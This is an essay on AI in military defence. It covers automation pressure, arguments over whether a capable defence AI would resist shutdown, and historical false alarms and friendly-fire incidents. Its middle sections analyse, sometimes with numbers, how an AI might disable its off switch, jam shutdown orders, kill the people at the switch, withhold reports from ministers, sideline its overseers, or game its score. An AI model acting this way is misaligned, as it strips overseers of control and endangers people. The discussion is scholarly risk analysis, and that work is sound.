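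Time pressure can lead people to lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. If officers need ten minutes to check a warning by hand and have only eight, they must skip the check or automate it. If they automate it, the president still decides, but relies on a machine's assessment of the warning. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work, could push all warfare beyond the speed of human thought. Commanders would then have to set out their intent before the fighting instead of directing it as it happens.

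Competition adds to the pressure to automate. In a hypothetical case, two rivals are evenly matched and face a 1 per cent yearly risk of accidental war as long as both keep people in their chains of command. If only one automates, it gains a clear advantage in battle. If both do, they are evenly matched again, but the risk of accidental war rises to 5 per cent. Each would prefer neither automating to both automating, yet each has a reason to automate whatever the other does. Torges says matching an adversary can become "a forced move", and Dubber and Lazar expect the same in cyberspace.

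The logic depends on leaders believing that automation is an advantage, and they can be wrong. According to AI Frontiers, many people before the First World War believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief hastened the war, although both technologies turned out to favour the defender. A government that automated early because of a similar mistake would increase the danger of accidental war and gain nothing. Holding back would be less of a disadvantage than it seemed, but neither the government nor its rivals would know that.

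The third route to losing control is dependence. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, reached 1.5 million users in six months. The article argues that the department should go further, put forces of AI agents under human commanders, and build trust in the agents by watching how they perform when cut off from command. It acknowledges that their abilities are uneven. In tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

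Once staff have stopped doing a job, they cannot easily take it back. Military Times observes that operators who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they need to supervise it. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 360 a day, with AI helping to sort through possible targets. It treats this as ordinary military use, unlike the nuclear scenarios. But if a headquarters came to rely on AI for that pace, switching it off during a war would mean giving up much of the campaign. Officers would therefore rarely be willing to override the AI, even though they would keep the authority to do so.

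Commanders have a strong interest in keeping control of their own forces, which limits how far the process can go. Torges expects them to accept safeguards against hackers and misaligned systems, because these protect their power. They are more likely to resist safeguards that would let others check their orders. China's leaders, according to AI Frontiers, want machines that follow orders from Beijing. So leaders are more likely to lose control of activities they do not watch closely, such as supply, intelligence summaries and routine targeting, than of the launch order.

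Governments' caution may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers the possibility that AI's dangers will make governments more careful about where they use it, and suggests that optimists and pessimists could both be right at different points in a technology's life. While a system is new, officers distrust it and check its work, as Petrov did. After it has worked well for years, they may see the checks as a waste of staff. A government's refusal to automate a decision in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what it will do once its officers trust the system.

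## Arguments about whether a capable defence AI would have reason to harm people

A faulty sensor or a hacker could set off most of the scenarios above, even if the AI had no dangerous goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about a different danger, in which an AI works well and harms people because harming them serves its goal. Such a goal requires no feelings or consciousness. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes an AI's motivations as just the strategies it follows to reach its objective.

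### The argument in numbered premises

Vold and Harris observe that supporters of the argument rarely set it out step by step. Their own reconstruction concerns a machine with a decisive advantage over all human intelligence. A defence AI needs less than that, because it starts with access to weapons or military networks:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, including one that gives no weight to human life.
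2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
3. People who can switch the system off or change its goal are therefore obstacles to that goal.
4. A defence AI already has the means to use force against obstacles.
5. So a capable defence AI whose goal gives no weight to human life would have a reason to harm the people who could stop it, and the means to do so.

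Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard defence of premise 1, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a machine could use that skill equally well to protect a city or to count the grains of sand on a beach. The writer Michael Chorost objects that a machine clever enough to imagine covering the Earth in solar panels would also know that doing so was wrong. On Bostrom's account, a machine could plan brilliantly without understanding morality, or could understand it and still have some stronger desire. Some officers have committed war crimes despite having studied the law of war. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, and it doesn't cover which goals engineers are likely to produce, though Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about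 the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

Premise 2 is about instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) called the tendencies to pursue such goals "drives" and argued that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thinks keeping the final goal can matter more to software than survival, because a copy with the same goal can carry on pursuing it. Such a system might let people delete it but still resist retraining.

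Omohundro later applied the argument to weapons. His article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* starts from military and economic competition, which rewards machines that act faster than people can. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013), he asks the reader to imagine designing Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not sufficient, because each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that they will land in a field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it. If a rocket would do $20 million of damage to a building, spending $100,000 to stop it is worthwhile once the chance of a hit exceeds 0.5 per cent.

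A system that makes such trade-offs consistently behaves as if it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro cites economists' proofs that a system whose choices fit no such score must sometimes make inconsistent choices. He argues that because lives are at stake, designers of missile defences will want to make their systems as consistent as they can, so military competition will produce the kind of system to which the argument about drives applies.

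This last step does not apply to Iron Dome itself. A controller that chooses only between firing and holding fire doesn't include its off switch or crew in its calculations, so it can't plan to protect itself from them. The argument begins to apply when a system chooses among many kinds of action and its model of the world includes itself and the people who run it. An AI agent that manages a battle through software tools is closer to meeting these conditions than an interceptor is.

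Premise 4 distinguishes the military case. Vold and Harris think that even an AI with narrow abilities could threaten humanity's existence if its domain were critical enough, and they give military decision-making as an example. But a system could deal with people who can override it without harming them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint by a mathematician, lists other options: the system could comply, make itself indispensable or influence those people. Its choice would depend on the drawbacks of each option, so the conclusion in step 5 is only that the system has a reason to harm people, not that it will.

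### A worked example with an off switch

Suppose that a system guards a base for 100 days and earns one point for each day it does so. There is a 30 per cent chance that its commanders will switch it off at day 50. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 points.

Alternatively, it can disable the switch, which costs 5 points but guarantees that it will run for all 100 days. That yields

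100 − 5 = 95 points.

A system whose only goal is to maximise its expected points will disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, simply because it earns no points while it is off.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends this reasoning to killing. A chess robot whose only goal is to win has a reason to stop a roboticist from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If it expects him to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because its score doesn't penalise doing so. This challenges the assurance roboticists often give nervous visitors that they can always unplug the machine. The base's guardian harms nobody just by disabling a switch, but harm follows if it can keep running only by acting against the people at the switch, or if it later makes a mistake that they can no longer interrupt.

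Deducting more than 10 points for disabling the switch would bring the yield below 85 and reverse the choice, but the penalty needed depends on the mission. If the system guards the base for 1,000 days, with the same chance of a shutdown at day 50, its expected score is 715 points if it leaves the switch alone and 995 if it disables it, so the penalty must exceed 280. The penalty must also be larger if the system expects to escape notice. In the original mission, if it predicts only a one in five chance that anyone will notice, the threshold rises from 10 points to 50. A penalty for disabling the switch also doesn't deter the system from getting the same result in other ways, such as jamming the radio link that carries the order.

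Changing what earns points may work better. Suppose the system gains a point for every day the base is safe, whoever defends it. If its replacement would do the job equally well, the system loses no points by being shut down, so it has no reason to give up 5 points to disable the switch. But if it predicts that the replacement would keep the base safe on only 60 per cent of days, the expected loss from a shutdown is 0.3 × 50 × 0.4 = 6 points, which is more than 5, so it disables the switch. Its commanders may have had good reasons for the replacement that the score leaves out, or the system's prediction may be wrong.

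### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro argued from examples like the chess robot. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and tried to express them mathematically. The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It concerns Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, an agent receives a reward and chooses an action, which leads to other states with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy does better. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a wide range of goals.

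A small example shows how the proof works. A system can accept a shutdown and remain off forever, or it can stay on and settle into guarding a port, an airfield or a dam. Only its average reward over the long run counts. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or 75 per cent. If the system had 999 possible end states while on, instead of three, staying on would be optimal in 99.9 per cent of cases.

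A system also has more power when it is on than when it is off. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that is off can get only one reward, which averages 1/2, while a system that is on can get the best of three, which averages 3/4.

The general theorem rests on symmetry. Whenever a set of rewards favours the branch with fewer options, swapping some of the rewards produces another set that favours the branch with more. Among all the rearrangements, therefore, at least as many favour the larger branch as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, being caught ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Under the same rules, most ways of scoring the game would make it optimal not to be caught. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if that were physically possible.

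The proof is sound, but it is weaker evidence about a real defence AI than this conclusion suggests. "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. An engineer who gives "off" the highest reward whenever a commander orders a halt has picked one of the six cases out of 24. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem. The proof also assumes that agents see the whole state of their world, which no army does. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power would take it away from others, which matters most for harm.

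The assumption that the agent is optimal is also unrealistic, since training on complex tasks rarely produces an optimal policy. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli dropped this assumption and proved that a much wider class of decision-makers tends to seek power. Decision-makers in this class are retargetable, which means that the same procedure would pursue a different goal if somebody changed its settings. The result is still about tendencies across many possible goals and does not establish what any particular machine would do.

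In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner himself argues that trained agents generally do not try to obtain reward. During training, rewards strengthen whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. A model rewarded for hitting drones might therefore learn to recognise drones and fire at them without representing a score that it could protect by staying on. Clark cites a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that more closely models trained systems. They argue formally that an agent which has learned a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But the result assumes that training gives the agent a goal and that the agent reasons about how to achieve it.

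In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much these theorems can reveal about the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. The theorems are most useful for answering people who think a machine could resist shutdown only if somebody had deliberately made it hostile. Measuring how often trained models resist shutdown requires experiments.

### Whether machines acquire drives

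Human beings want to survive, and often to dominate, because evolution favoured ancestors who did. An air-defence computer did not evolve and has only the objectives that engineers give it, so on this view it will not seek power unless somebody builds it to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is the best-known defender of this position. Turner and colleagues cite him and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among those who attribute the fear of power-seeking machines to a habit of treating machines like people. Many highly intelligent people have no wish to command anyone, which gives the position some support.

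Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks an AI's motives could be less human than an alien's, because the alien would at least have evolved, but he denies that an instrumental goal needs an instinct behind it. People have no natural drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. The system that guards a base for points would disable its off switch for the same sort of reason. Bostrom's reply succeeds for systems that plan ahead, but LeCun is right about most of the automation now in air defence, because it follows fixed rules for engaging missiles and does not search for plans.

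A more technical objection accepts that machines will have goals but denies that those goals will converge on seeking power. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires. According to Clark, Gallow finds that this agent is biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, though neither bias guarantees how it will act. He finds no bias towards survival, and puts the odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival at no better than even. If he is right, premise 2 is too strong.

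Clark replies that the argument that a system has reason to avoid shutdown does not depend on its goals being random. If a job takes 100 days, stopping at day 50 leaves part of it undone, by definition. This applies to defence, because armies want continuing protection and will choose goals accordingly. Clark concedes, however, that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size. In the example of the base, the penalty for disabling the switch might be 20 points instead of 5. The system's expected score would then be 80 if it disabled the switch and 85 if it didn't, so it would leave the switch alone, although staying on would still be useful. Bostrom also limits his claim about resources, saying that an agent facing rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by expanding.

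Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, has proposed a way to remove the incentive. His system would compare plans only within futures of the same length, and would have no preference between a long future and a short one. In the 100-day future, the base's guardian would score 100 points if it left the switch alone and 95 if it tried to disable it. Trying would gain it nothing in the 50-day future either, so it would never try. Clark accepts that his argument does not cover a system with such gaps in its preferences.

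Thornley's proposal is good evidence that competence alone does not make a machine resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about the machines that armed forces will buy, because someone has to design them not to resist and confirm that this property survives training. The missile defence designers Omohundro describes also have a reason to leave the property out, because they want a system that can trade any outcome against any other. Such a system will compare 100 days of defence with 50, so it may have a reason to resist being shut down early.

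### Human restraint, maintenance and institutions

Bostrom wrote in 2012, before anyone had built a capable AI by training it on an enormous quantity of human writing. That training method now gives sceptics one of their best arguments. A language model learns from books, laws, military histories and letters in which people nearly always treat killing as grave and usually follow orders as they were intended. A model ordered to defend a base therefore has what it needs to understand that shooting the commander would not carry out the order. Its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals, so premise 1, though true, might have little relevance to it.

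Bostrom's paper comes closest to this argument where he remarks that an AI made from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, might inherit human motives. He warns that the copying, or later enhancements to the machine, could corrupt those motives. Training on text copies less of a person than copying a brain would. A model can learn what people consider wrong without being guided by it, and the armed forces may train it further to be less reluctant to use force. Human writing also describes mutinies, massacres and coups, and includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Vold and Harris point out that humans themselves are far from reliably kind to one another. If a model can pick up human restraint from what it reads, it can presumably pick up the human wish to survive as well, so this argument is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that machines lack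 such wishes.

Given these considerations, an AI seems less likely than it did in 2012 to interpret a harmless-sounding order in a way that kills people. It is still uncertain what a model will do under pressures that its training never covered, which are common in war.

Another objection is that a defence AI depends on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its cables, so it would soon break down if it attacked human beings. This dependence is real and extensive, because the factories that make advanced chips need thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI capable of planning a war against its operators could presumably recognise that it depends on them.

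But an AI that depends on some people has a reason to protect only those people, and only for as long as it needs them. If an AI guarding a base has spare parts for 120 days and a mission that ends after 100, its need for repairs restrains it very little. On a longer mission it would need technicians to keep working, but it wouldn't need to leave them in charge. Bostrom argues that an AI that cooperates because cooperation is useful will stop when its situation changes, and that its behaviour would then "instantly take a sinister turn". Armed forces are already planning to automate resupply, which would reduce the number of people the AI needs. Its dependence on people to maintain its hardware is therefore a good argument that it won't exterminate humanity next year, but gives little reason to think it won't kill a few people who are in its way.

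The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most influential case that institutions will keep AI an ordinary tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says their "normal technology" view treats AI like steam or electricity, as a powerful but manageable technology that spreads unevenly while institutions adapt to it. Applied to defence, the view implies that however intelligent a system is, it gets a password, a radio link or a missile only when an organisation gives it one, and armies have long experience of restricting dangerous equipment. Electricity killed many people in its early years, and societies responded with fuses, wiring codes and inspections. If the same happens with AI, a badly chosen goal will cause accidents, people will learn from them, and no system will hold enough power for its instrumental goals to matter.

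This objection disputes only premise 4. It is probably the strongest of the five, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside a machine. It does depend on institutions learning faster than the danger grows. Civilian regulators learn from many small, public accidents, whereas military accidents are often secret and the first serious one could start a war. An electrical current also doesn't try to get round a fuse, but Omohundro warns that an AI system with a reason to break its constraints would seek out exactly those situations in which the engineers' model of it was wrong. The Federation describes a rival "autonomous power" view, on which gaps in oversight could let AI systems become threats in their own right. The two views differ mainly over how capable the systems will become and how quickly. Both allow for serious harm, since even the normal-technology view counts brittle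 systems and automation bias among the main risks.

### Malice, indifference and mistaken benevolence

A malicious AI, of the kind that films usually show and sceptics find easy to dismiss, would need a utility function that gives higher scores when people suffer. This is unlikely to arise by accident, but Omohundro points out that someone could create it deliberately with a simple change to a system's utility function. He ranks harmful systems in seven categories, starting with "sloppy" ones, which their makers meant to be safe. The worse categories include "sadistic" systems, which gain when they thwart the goals of others, and "murderous" systems, which gain from destroying other systems. An engineer might score an anti-tank drone in much the same way as a murderous system. The drone's safety would then depend on the limits on its choice of targets, and anyone able to edit those limits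 could make an ordinary weapon behave maliciously.

Indifference is easier to produce than hostility, because the designer only has to leave something out. Vold and Harris quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared the danger to a hydroelectric scheme that floods an anthill. The engineer has nothing against ants but doesn't take them into account. Vold and Harris also describe a robot vacuum cleaner, scored on the dirt it picks up, that learns to dump the dirt and clean it up again. An air-defence system scored on the missiles it destroys would have a similar incentive, without being hostile to the people underneath. It would score higher by stopping 90 missiles out of 100 than by stopping ten out of ten, so provoking an attack would raise its score even though ten missiles would get through. A score that counted damage on the ground could fix this fault, but preventing others would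 mean counting everything else that people care about.

A system that gives people's welfare the correct weight could still take control away from them. Clark argues that a goal of protecting people rules out destroying them, but still allows the system to manage the few who can override it. A defence AI might judge, perhaps correctly the first time, that ministers would overreact to a border clash, and keep the report from them until the danger had passed.

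Clark argues that an AI's concern for welfare gives little protection to the people who can override it. Suppose a system is meant to protect ten million people, and 100 officials can override it. Ruining the lives of all 100 would lose only 0.001 per cent of the welfare it is trying to protect. If the system estimated that acting without their interference would raise total welfare by 0.1 per cent, it would expect to gain 100 times as much as it lost. On Clark's account, the goal itself deters the system from harming the officials only if their share of the population is at least as large as the proportional gain in welfare from sidelining them, which here would require 10,000 officials.

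His result depends on three conditions: the system gives everyone's welfare equal weight when adding it up, sidelining the officials harms only them, and the system sees no value in correction by its overseers. Clark also assumes one of the ratios in his calculation instead of basing it on evidence. The second condition is hard to believe in defence, where removing the officials also removes the public's protection against the machine's mistakes. However, a system sure of its own judgement would ignore that loss, so the third condition matters most. Clark agrees that an AI has a reason to keep its overseers in charge if it expects to be wrong sometimes and expects them to notice. He draws here on earlier research into the design of off switches.

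Mistaken benevolence needs a different remedy from malice or indifference. Engineers can remove a malicious objective or add what an indifferent one omits. But if a system already values what people value and is too confident about how to achieve it, strengthening those values will not by itself make it safer.

### The argument from ignorance

People who follow this dispute sometimes conclude that there is no reason to expect malice from a defence AI and no reason to rule it out. This may be a fair description of ignorance, but it doesn't justify deploying the system or treating harm as likely. Optimists do the first because they see no reason to expect harm, while pessimists do the second because nobody can exclude it.

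Giving every possibility an equal chance does not produce a reliable estimate of the risk, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the only possibilities are harm and no harm, the chance of harm is one half. If harm is divided into malice, indifference and mistaken benevolence, the chance rises to three quarters. Omohundro's seven kinds of harmful system and one kind of safe system make it seven eighths, while a sceptic could list nine safe kinds and one harmful kind and make it one tenth. None of these estimates uses evidence about an actual machine. Similarly, the theorem's 75 per cent is a count of possible rewards, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the chance that a real system would resist shutdown.

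The argument also addresses only malice, but an AI without malice could still kill people through indifference or mistaken benevolence. A better question is whether there is any reason to expect unauthorised harm of any kind. Arguments about instrumental goals give some reason to expect it from systems that plan over long periods and have wide access, while human training data and careful institutions give some reason not to. These considerations provide some guidance, but not enough to estimate a probability.

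Vold and Harris decline to assign probabilities because an existential catastrophe would be unprecedented, which leaves no past cases to measure. Yet they later call the danger from an uncontrollable AI "a (very) low probability risk". Their premises show only that such a system is possible, which is compatible with a probability of one in a billion or one in three.

A government still has to decide whether to deploy the system. Suppose a new defence AI would save 1,000 lives by stopping attacks, but losing control of it would kill ten million people. Deploying it saves lives on balance only if the chance of losing control is below one in 10,000. Not knowing the chance is no reason to think it is that low, so anyone who wants to deploy the system needs evidence about that particular system. The possibility of disaster is also not enough on its own to justify refusing the system, because 1,000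 people would die without it.

Some decisions don't require an estimate of how likely an AI is to have harmful goals. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard national security formula in which risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. Nobody knows how large the threat from an AI's own goals is. But if two versions of a system do the same job and one has half the access to weapons and networks, then under the formula that version has half the vulnerability and so half the risk, however large the threat is. The choice is difficult only when the extra access would also improve the defence, and it then requires evidence about how the system behaves.

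## The record of automated and AI-assisted defence systems

Armed forces began to rely on computers for early warning and air defence during the Cold War, so we have decades of evidence about how automated defence systems behave. Official inquiries examined several of their failures in detail. Most of these systems followed fixed rules, and only the cases from 2026 involve modern AI.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

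On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters that controlled American bombers. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and judged the warning false within about six minutes. Investigators found that data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD then built a separate facility for its tests.

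On 3 June 1980, screens at US Strategic Air Command headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers doubted the warning because the missile counts kept changing without any pattern and did not match those on other command posts' screens. The fault recurred three days later. Investigators traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning network constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. No software checked the messages for such errors.

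As in the early-warning scenario, most warnings will be false when attacks are rare, even if the sensor never misses one. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day and that false alarms occur on one day in 10,000. A million days will then bring about one true warning and 100 false ones, so

chance that a warning is right = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

Officers still have to take the warning seriously, because it raises the estimated probability of an attack about 10,000-fold. That justifies an urgent check, but not a launch. The assumed false-alarm rate is also low by the standards of 1980. NORAD's three false warnings came within 211 days, about one every 70 days. At that rate, which comes from an unusually bad period, only about one warning in 14,000 would indicate a real attack.

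A second sensor makes warnings much more reliable if its false alarms are independent of the first's. Both sensors would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a warning from both would be right about 99 per cent of the time. But if one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both sensors, the figure would fall to about 50 per cent. In 1979 the agreement between command posts was not evidence of an attack, because they were all displaying the same simulation. The radar and satellite stations provided the independent check.

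The probability that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 per day, and a warning from the same single sensor would be right 91 per cent of the time. Governments are therefore most likely to act on a false warning during a crisis, when they have better reason than usual to believe it.

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had never been completely sure. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. By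 Petrov's account, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log.

### Automation bias and Petrov's doubt

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers a highly but not perfectly reliable aid for a simulated flying task. Those volunteers made both kinds of error and monitored the flight less well than volunteers without the aid.

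Language models seem to have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking the models' answers, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

Workload, as well as laziness, can lead analysts to skip checks. Suppose that an AI tool makes one serious error in every 1,000 reports and that a proper check takes ten minutes. An analyst who checks every report will spend about 167 hours for each error she finds. Her commander may reasonably want her to spend that time on other work, and the checks become harder to justify as the tool becomes more accurate. Training analysts to be vigilant is therefore unlikely to be enough if careful checking puts them behind on their other work.

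Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But armies cannot count on having a Petrov, and his reasons for doubting the warning are hard to turn into rules. The warning showed five missiles, and he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more. If the rule were to ignore any warning of fewer than ten, an enemy who learned of it could fire nine at the capital. He also knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but radar detects a missile only after it has risen over the horizon, so waiting for radar would use up much of a flight that lasts about half an hour. Finally, he distrusted the system because it was new, but a new system's warning may still be correct.

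Engineers could train a model on past false alarms, but these would not have included this effect of sunlight, which nobody had recorded before. They could instead make the model flag anything unlike its training data. But a real nuclear attack would also be unlike that data, because the only examples are simulated, so the model might well flag a true warning along with the false ones.

Petrov is also famous partly because he was right. If the attack had been real, the same scepticism would have left his country little time to respond. The case is good evidence that a person can notice something a machine's designers overlooked, but it is little help in estimating how often officers would do so.

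### Aircraft mistaken for threats

Air-defence crews have much less time to question their information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But members of the crew told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, he fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data, and recommended changing how the displays showed altitude.

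During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them as missiles. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery had received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew had trained to react quickly. The battery also lacked communications that might have given the crew a fuller picture. A day later the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. On 2 April the Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

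The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. With so many friendly flights and dozens of batteries operating, even very rare misclassifications were likely to kill a friendly crew eventually.

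A person in the loop did not prevent a similar mistake two decades later. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy's investigation, quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

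### Perimeter and partial delegation

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if a first strike killed the people with authority to order it. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* cites it as evidence that the debate about automating nuclear command is old.

Former Soviet officers have described how the system worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. Its sensors then monitored for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while its computers checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If there were explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners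 considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

Perimeter has never been activated in a war, so no inquiry has examined its performance, and the main evidence is those officers' accounts. One of them, Valery Yarynich, argued that it made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real instead of launching at once.

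That is a serious argument, and it applies to an AI system too. But the officers in Perimeter's bunker would be in a worse position than Petrov, who could ask his superiors whether the radars had detected anything. They would receive the decision only after losing contact with the people who could correct a mistake. They would still be humans in the loop, but with almost all their information coming from the system, they would have very little basis for refusing to launch.

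### The Chinese ship in 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which broke the story for CNN on 18 September, describes a near miss that began in an intelligence office. During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

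A special operations analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, but the boarding never started. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found the error.

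No official inquiry has published its findings, so the account depends on anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them described preparations to board, and two sources said that aircraft were airborne. Only one source said that the AI-generated report "almost started a war", and the same source called it entirely false. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes those two remarks to different people, but Hindustan Times, like Israel National News, attributes both to one person.

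CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told Europa Press (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026) that the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* credits the story to the department, which is hard to reconcile with that refusal.

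The preparations are fairly well supported, but the claim that war nearly broke out is one person's judgement. China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. It would also help to know why officials looked again, because a routine check would be more reassuring than one that happened by luck.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer on screen knows that it came from a chatbot, but a report in the standard format looks like the work of a trained person who has checked the facts. Thorne argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that this gives errors unearned authority. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong answers to physics questions from real expertise.

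Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the analyst had used the wrong kind of tool, because the chatbot was not designed for targeting. He is probably right, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes that mistake easy to make. The strategy calls for giving advanced AI tools to about three million staff, at every level of classification, according to The Indian Express, and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs their use. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

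### The school at Minab

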